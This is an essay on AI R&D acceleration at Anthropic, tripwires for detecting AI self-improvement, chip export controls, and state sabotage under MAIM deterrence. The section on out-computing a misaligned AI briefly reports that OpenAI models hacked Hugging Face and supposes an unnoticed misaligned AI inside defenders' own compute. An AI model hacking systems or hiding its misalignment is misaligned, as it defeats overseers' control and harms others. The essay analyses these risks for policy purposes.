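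METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it considered that number very uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

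Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links dangerous capabilities to stronger precautions, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company tests for a sustained twofold acceleration that it can attribute to AI. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work.

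This is less clear on METR's own figures. If progress has gone from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the speed to 1.8. By the same calculation, METR's best guess of 1.9 for the total speed gives about 1.7 for AI alone, and its range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6. The best guess for AI alone is therefore a little below the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides of it. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained adds a further delay, because someone has to decide how many months are enough.

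Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

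McCandlish has a point about the roadmap, because the best evidence that a company is accelerating is often a description of what made it faster, and publishing that could speed up everyone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests giving the most sensitive metrics only to governments or outside auditors. The public would then have to trust them, as it now has to trust METR. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

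This access has already been useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and coarse questions, and to an argument that did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover. METR later examined the company's August risk report along with a private version. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

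Even well-informed people were surprised by how much progress had accelerated. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

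### What a rival state could see

A foreign government has to monitor a rival's AI development from outside. Analysts can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses from satellite photographs of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Spies and trade records can help to track chip purchases, and companies find it hard to hide the hiring of a well-known researcher. Together, this evidence gives a reasonable idea of how much compute a rival has and how fast the total is growing.

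Watching a company's chips and electricity gives a much poorer idea of what its compute is for than of how much it has. A company that moves chips from serving customers to running AI researchers may use the same buildings and about the same amount of power. A better algorithm needs no new building. Since the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, a rival that watched only the company's chips and electricity could have missed it.

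The difficulty of detecting self-improvement in time is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state can time the sabotage correctly only if it can see the bid coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could see well enough to do this.

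The article's main criticism is that compute, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Its developers attributed the lower cost partly to better algorithms, and senior American policymakers said the model had surprised them. The article also predicts that progress will come in bursts that intelligence agencies are too slow to follow, and that the work will be spread over many laboratories and sites.

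False alarms and missed warnings could both be disastrous. If China bought a large number of advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project, and China might retaliate. If American agencies overlooked an important new algorithm, China might win the race before anyone responded. A government that fears a missed warning more than a false alarm has a reason to attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

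Spying on the laboratories themselves would fill some of the gaps. But a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to get there, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Anthropic had much the same difficulty with METR's report. States might also spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this criticism. They want states to develop ways of distinguishing destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. They regard espionage against a rival's project as relatively easy, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, if development becomes less centralised or needs less compute. The article argues that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late, and that either government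 is unlikely to tell the two kinds of project apart accurately and quickly enough.

The case for MAIM is stronger than the article suggests. Deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge, since a government may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance of being caught. If self-improvement needs a lot of compute for experiments, which is still an open question, it could only happen in large facilities that are hard to hide. AI companies are also now collecting the evidence themselves. If an internal document contains the latest automation figures, a spy no longer has to infer a company's progress from electricity use and job advertisements.

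But a spy with every document would know only as much as the company does. METR had eleven weeks, extensive data and help from Anthropic's own specialists, and it could not narrow the answer further than 1.3 to 3. A foreign government would probably have worse evidence when deciding whether to attack. The article also describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. Mutual deterrence needs each country to be able to watch the other, but China might be able to watch the United States fairly well without being watched in return.

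### What a delay costs

Suppose capability doubles every four months, which is roughly how fast Anthropic says METR's time horizon has been growing. If the response comes six months after self-improvement starts, capability will have grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model that could do 16-hour tasks at the start could then do tasks of about 45 hours.

If progress runs ten times faster, capability doubles every 12 days, and the same six months contain 15 doublings.

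| Speed of progress | Time to double | Doublings in six months | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 15 | 32,768-fold |

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally. It would raise the time horizon from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take more than 250 working years, and nobody knows what a time horizon would mean at that length. A tenfold speed-up might also not last for six months if the developer ran short of compute or ideas. But the time available to respond shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. To keep the growth in capability to 2.8-fold when progress is ten times faster, the response would have to come within 18 days.

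Real delays have been longer than six months. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 but published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months later. At one doubling every four months, 13 months means growth by a factor of about 9.5. This comparison is a little unfair to METR, since causes other than AI were probably important at first and Anthropic published its own estimates in the meantime. A few weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 at 1.7 times.

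But the investigation alone took 85 days from start to publication. In that time, capability would grow 1.6-fold at the current rate, and about 128-fold if progress were ten times faster. Occasional reviews by outsiders may be enough now, but they would be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

### What a usable tripwire would need

A tripwire has to use data from inside the company, including results for models that it hasn't released. It has to measure how fast research is going as well as how much of it AI does, because AI can speed up research a great deal before it leads most of the work. Readings would have to come at least every few weeks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators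 stay permanently, they could take readings this often, which an eleven-week investigation does not allow.

The rule also has to say in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold of two, a rule that required 95 percent confidence in a doubling would not have taken effect, but one that applied whenever a doubling was reasonably possible would have. The burden of proof therefore matters more than the threshold. Since the evidence takes months to gather and the time to respond keeps shrinking, it makes more sense to require the company to show that it is below the threshold.

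How sensitive the tripwire should be depends on the response it triggers. If the response is to move some chips from research to serving customers, a false alarm loses the company a few months of progress, and it can move the chips back. Evidence like METR's is a reasonable basis for doing that. If the response is an attack on another country's data centres, a false alarm could start a war, and no measure available to a foreign government seems reliable enough to justify an attack. The people in charge need to agree on the response beforehand, because a government that starts debating its options after the alarm might not cut any compute within the 18 days.

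Compute may be the best place to start. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check how many chips a company has assigned to research without judging how capable its models are or trusting what those models say. Counting chips wouldn't detect a better algorithm, but a sudden shift of chips towards AI-run research could be an early warning, perhaps weeks before the resulting models were tested on any benchmark.

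## Can racing ahead and withholding chips slow a rival?

A government can start racing a rival and withholding chips from it years before any AI begins to improve itself, so neither measure depends on a tripwire. Under this plan, the leading country builds or buys most of the world's compute and denies its rival advanced chips and the machines that make them. Once AI becomes dangerous, the leader slows down and uses its lead to do safety research, with the rival too far behind to catch up in the meantime.

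Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, explains that governments can control chips more easily than algorithms or know-how, partly because chips depend on a narrow, specialised supply chain. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026).

### Racing and withholding have different effects

If research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.7, a leader with five times its rival's compute does research about 3.1 times as fast (5^0.7). The leader can get this advantage by increasing its own compute or by limiting its rival's. Suppose two countries start with equal compute and would each need three years to develop superintelligence.

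| | Leader arrives after | Rival arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 36 months | 36 months | None |
| Leader has five times as much | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| Rival has a fifth as much | 36 months | 111 months | 75 months |

Racing doesn't delay the rival, and it brings the world's first superintelligence forward by two years, which is dangerous if nobody knows how to make one safe. Withholding chips lengthens the leader's lead without making the first superintelligence arrive sooner. The three years are made up, and the rule is least reliable for cuts as deep as this one, but the contrast between racing and withholding chips doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

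Export controls can keep a rival's stock of chips from growing, but they can't take away chips it already owns. Stopping that growth matters a lot when everyone else's stock is growing quickly. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that received no new chips would fall behind by a factor of five in about 16 months.

### Who has the compute

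The United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate uses customs records, which are informative because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker.

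Everyone else shares what remains. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at less than 5 percent.

An advantage of about seven to one would make American research four times as fast as Chinese research under the same rule. But companies train the models, and no American company has close to 72 percent of the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Google, which has the most, holds roughly a quarter. If the Chinese government pooled all the country's chips in one project, Google's advantage would be only 2.5 to one, and its research would be 1.9 times as fast. China hasn't done this, and its largest sites are still small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus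 2 in Tennessee.

### Export controls late in 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In January 2026 it relaxed them for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing export applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

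Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to congressional data in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had warned that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

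Far fewer arrived, largely because Beijing is trying to reduce China's dependence on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed products there in the previous quarter.

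Smugglers have brought in about as much compute as Beijing was keeping out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong add up to nearly the same amount.

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached it in two ways. One started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and considered values from 10 to 80 percent. Trade statistics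 offer some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing anything. This was mostly legal until recently. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese companies rent. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the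 equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Nobody knows yet how well this will work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. A company might therefore stay below it by renting a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a large model but could be enough for small experiments or for running AI systems that do research. Exporters also have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, which an intermediary can try to hide.

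### What China can make for itself

Denying a rival finished chips achieves little if it can soon make its own. Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

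Controls on components and machinery account for much of this gap. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on foreign supplies that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

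As Chinese memory production grows, processors will become the main problem. Export controls also cover advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. Huawei's manufacturer can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

These forecasts suggest that controls on tools and memory will do more lasting damage to Chinese AI than controls on finished chips, which are easier to smuggle and which companies can rent without importing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is less bleak for China. It assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, but it measures compute by electricity use, which overstates the computing power of less efficient chips.

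### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this estimate is indirect evidence about China's lag.

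The gap in capability can be growing even though a four-month lag seems very short for a compute disadvantage of seven to one. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the index. Gaining 8 points in four months is a rate of 24 a year, well above the 15 a year that Epoch AI measured for the period after April 2024. If the frontier has sped up, a developer four months behind is further behind in capability than it would have been with the same lag two years ago.

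Other measures make the gap look smaller still. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports Stanford's finding that Chinese models had almost caught up in performance. The finding rests on a 2.7 percent gap in scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, but the scores imply that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Such votes may be a poor measure of how useful a model is in research. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a similarly small gap, from Bloomberg Intelligence.

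These figures don't show what the lag would have been without export controls. Egan told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI. Egan also reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said his company's problem was the ban on chips, never a lack of money, though the chief executive has reason to want the ban lifted.

Money probably is a problem for other Chinese companies. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both export controls and limited capital for the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, spent together. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies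 to spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and China's major companies $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one, which is almost the same as the ratio in compute. These figures don't show that money explains the whole gap, because companies that can't buy the chips they want will also spend less.

Chips are scarce enough in China to support a large black market, so export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. The size of the slowdown is much harder to establish. It may be only a few months so far, and it should grow if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects.

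### How copying shrinks a lead

A follower can make up for some of its missing compute by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions. This costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers independently. Egan gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model a little more than four months after o1 came out. Many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, either by distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

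Heffernan relays an IFP estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

But distillation works only on a model that the copier can use. If the leading company kept its best models for its own researchers during an intelligence explosion, rivals could not distill them. Its lead might then grow much faster than it has so far, although the company would lose the revenue from selling those models.

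A rival could still erase the whole lead at once by stealing the parameters of an unreleased model. But with a fifth of the leader's compute, it could run only a fifth as many copies. The leader would then progress three times as fast as the rival and pull ahead again until the next theft. This is why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) considers total compute more important than whether a Chinese model matches an American one on benchmarks.

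### Keeping more compute than a misaligned AI

The same strategy could in principle work against a misaligned AI. Defenders would try to hold far more compute than the AI could obtain, so that their own AI systems could find security flaws, develop countermeasures and do research faster than the misaligned AI could.

The defenders' lead over a misaligned AI would depend on how much of the world's compute they could use. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia alone will probably ship more than that in 2026. If a misaligned AI took over a site as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, it would have about half a percent of Stanford's total. Under the 0.7-power rule, the rest of the world could do research about 40 times as fast as the AI. But most of those chips are in use for other work and belong to competing companies. If only 1 percent of them were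 available for defence, the defenders would be 1.7 times as fast. Even that lead may not be enough, because an attacker may need to find only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed.

The more serious problem is that the misaligned AI may be running on the defenders' own chips. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies with the most compute. If the leader's best AI is misaligned and nobody has noticed, buying more chips makes the danger worse. The variant therefore works only if the defenders already have AI they can trust or can do the work with weaker models.

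### Will the leader spend its lead?

Racing against a rival carries the same danger. In the example with two equal countries, a fivefold increase in the leader's compute brings superintelligence forward from month 36 to month 12. If the leader then spends its entire 24-month lead on safety, superintelligence still arrives in month 36. If it spends only a third of the lead, superintelligence arrives in month 20, 16 months earlier than without the race. Safety work during the lead may be more useful than earlier work, because researchers could study AI much closer to the dangerous kind, but the leader gains this advantage only if it pauses to do that work.

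Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, once took an informal show of hands on how big a lead the leading company would have and how much of it the company would give up for safety. The answers came to about three months and a third of the lead. That leaves one month for a problem that Larsen and Dean think would probably take more than a year. This is weak evidence because it records only one group's expectations. But three months isn't far below the gaps that Epoch AI measures, and better evidence on how much of a lead a company would give up is hard to find.

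One reason for pessimism is that each American company decides for itself whether to use the country's lead over China to slow down. If the best American company is seven months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can't spend seven months on safety without losing first place. The government could make all American companies slow down together, but it would need to know how large the lead over China was, and smuggling, cloud rentals and secret models make that hard to measure.

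A large compute advantage could also let the leader do safety work continuously instead of waiting for a final pause. A leader with five times its rival's research compute could move four fifths of that compute to safety work and still improve its AI as fast as the rival. It would keep its lead for as long as its compute advantage lasted. If the rival copied the leader, it would improve faster than its chips alone would allow, so the leader could move less compute to safety work without losing ground. However, a rival that depends on copying would also slow down when the leader did.

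### The case for a democratic lead

Supporters of a democratic lead accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies would have a chance of making powerful AI safe and consistent with liberal values. Authoritarian governments could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They are also more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident if they lead.

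Anthropic also believes that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped both now, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough to give up several months for safety and still be ahead. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit commercially from this policy, but Epoch AI's smuggling figures and IFP's distillation estimate support its view that the loopholes matter.

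The argument for a democratic lead is strongest when the main danger is what a government would do with an obedient AI. It is weaker if the main danger is misalignment, because a misaligned AI built in a democracy could be just as deadly. A lead then helps only if the democracy is more willing than its rival to slow down, or more likely to admit that something has gone wrong. A free press and independent evaluators make it plausible that a democracy would be more likely to admit a problem, but competition between American companies counts against its being more willing to slow down.

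Phillips-Robins and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want to shift relative progress towards democracies and say that the AI buildout as a whole doesn't need to go faster. Yet most of their domestic recommendations would help democracies build data centres sooner, through faster permits and grid connections. That would probably speed up the whole buildout unless something else slowed down. Closing export control loopholes fits their aim better, because it would increase democracies' lead without giving American companies more compute.

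Withholding chips can also make a rival more determined to build its own. Egan notes that China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests it would accept a slower AI industry for some years in return for independence. Egan also warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate American allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers. If that happened, the United States would lose some of its control over who gets advanced chips.

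## Can a state stop a rival's AI project by sabotage or attack?

Export controls can't take away the chips a rival already has. To stop the rival from using them, a state would have to hack its computers, cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. Physical attacks are possible. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and some were still out of service half a year later. It is less clear how long an attack would delay a whole country's AI effort, or how a nuclear-armed rival would respond.

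### From an airstrike clause to mutual sabotage

The best-known early proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that the world should stop training more powerful AI. Governments would agree to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Yudkowsky wanted nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

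His airstrike would enforce a rule that also applied to the countries sending the aircraft. MIRI notes that this works only if outsiders can detect dangerous progress at some stage, and if stopping it at that stage prevents anyone from building smarter-than-human AI.

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which doesn't need a treaty. It argues that if every great power expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none should dare to make one. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

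They meant MAIM both as a forecast and as advice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two, because states might behave this way even if it were unwise, or fail to do so even if it were the safest course. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

### Two fears and a ladder

The first fear behind MAIM is that a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They write that an American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia.

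The second fear is that the rival loses control of its AI, which then threatens every other country too. A state that believes both outcomes would threaten its survival has a reason to act even if it doesn't know whether the AI would obey the rival.

The threatened state would start with small measures. Suppose Chinese spies learned that an American company was about to hand over its research to a huge number of AIs. China could secretly tamper with the training run to make the new model worse. If the company started again, China could openly attack the data centre's computers. It could then strike the building or its power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, an escalation ladder like this gives the target chances to back down, and suits an attacker who doesn't know which methods will work.

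Delaney's list of steps a state might take also includes hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and assassinating leading AI researchers. The most extreme is exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and damage electronics across a continent. He thinks a state is much less likely to take the severe steps than the mild ones.

To keep this stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and keep discussing which AI projects would provoke sabotage. They also want AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. They recommend that states avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should build data centres in remote places, so that an attack kills fewer people, and stop short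 of the highest level of cybersecurity. A worried rival has less need for missiles if it can still spy and hack.

### Whether to strike or wait

A state deciding whether to attack doesn't know how dangerous the rival's project is. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if the project ended in disaster, and 30 units through retaliation and lost trade if it attacked. Suppose also that an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing the disaster.

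| | The project would end in disaster | The project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | −80 | −30 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

The −80 consists of the 30 units that the attack costs plus half of the 100 that the disaster would cost. With these numbers, striking is better only if the chance of disaster is above 60 percent. In general, a state should strike if

chance of disaster × chance that the attack prevents it > cost of attack / cost of disaster

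The numbers are invented, but most of the argument over MAIM is about one of these four quantities. A computer virus that costs 5 units and has a 20 percent chance of success is worth using once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent, so the mild steps on the ladder come first. If the missile strike were certain to work, its threshold would drop from 60 to 30 percent. But if the risk of nuclear war raised its cost to 80 units, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success would not be justified even if disaster were certain.

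Waiting can bring better evidence, but the chance of success may fall as the rival gets closer to finishing or improves its defences. A state that expects this may strike before it is convinced that the danger is real. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned of such an outcome soon after the MAIM paper appeared. Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

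Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a country from continuing its AI project. Halting the project would leave the country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carries on must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. If it also refused inspections and negotiations, other states would learn how belligerent it was. They doubt that any state expecting such a response would race at all costs. The point about spending is a good one, but it is an argument that threats would slow a determined rival, not that they would stop it.

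### How much delay a partial strike buys

Under the 0.7-power rule, halving a rival's research compute slows its research about 1.6 times, which delays a 12-month intelligence explosion by 7.5 months. But that assumes the rival never replaces its chips. If it replaces them before the explosion is over,

delay = rebuilding time × (1 − remaining share of compute^0.7)

| Research compute destroyed | Rebuilding takes 6 months | Rebuilding takes 12 months | No rebuilding |
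|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 90 percent | 4.8 months | 9.6 months | 48 months |

If the rival still has its algorithms and models, one strike can't delay it longer than rebuilding takes, even if the attacker destroys every chip. The table also assumes that the new chips all arrive on the last day of rebuilding. If they arrive gradually, the delay is shorter.

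The rival can also move its surviving chips into research. In Larsen and Dean's example, research takes 64 percent of a company's compute. If a strike destroys half the chips and the company puts the rest into research, it still has 78 percent of its former research compute. Its research runs at 84 percent of the old speed, and the 12-month explosion takes just over 14 months even if the company rebuilds nothing. The company would have no chips left for its customers, but a government that thought it was in a race for survival might order this anyway.

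The time needed to replace destroyed chips matters as much as the damage. A country whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, would replace a loss of half its compute in about seven months. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. A strike therefore works better when combined with a chip embargo. This combination would hurt China much more than the United States, since Chinese factories make so few advanced chips. But an attack on TSMC's plants in Taiwan would leave American companies without replacements too.

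Tampering with software may delay a rival even less than destroying hardware. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and MIRI expects them to notice the damage and return to an earlier version. If they discover the tampering after three weeks, they lose roughly three weeks of work. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, which slowed both AI projects but didn't stop them. MIRI's author had not seen an exercise in which spying, hacking or missiles halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

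### Stuxnet and Osirak

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. MIRI says it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Ivanka Barzashka examined international inspectors' data in 2013 and questioned whether the worm had set the programme back much, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attack. If a similar worm destroyed 11 percent of an AI project's chips, then under the 0.7-power rule, research would go about 8 percent slower until the company replaced them. AI chips may also be harder to attack with one worm, because a project can use several kinds of hardware in data centres run by different companies.

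In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to having nuclear weapons.

Both precedents suggest an attack can delay a project, and Osirak suggests it can also make a government more determined. A similar reaction would be especially bad for AI. Before an attack, a country's best AI may belong to companies that sell it to the public and publish something about its risks. Afterwards, the government might take over the work, hide it and give it far more money. The parallel is imperfect because a hidden AI project would still need many chips.

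### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

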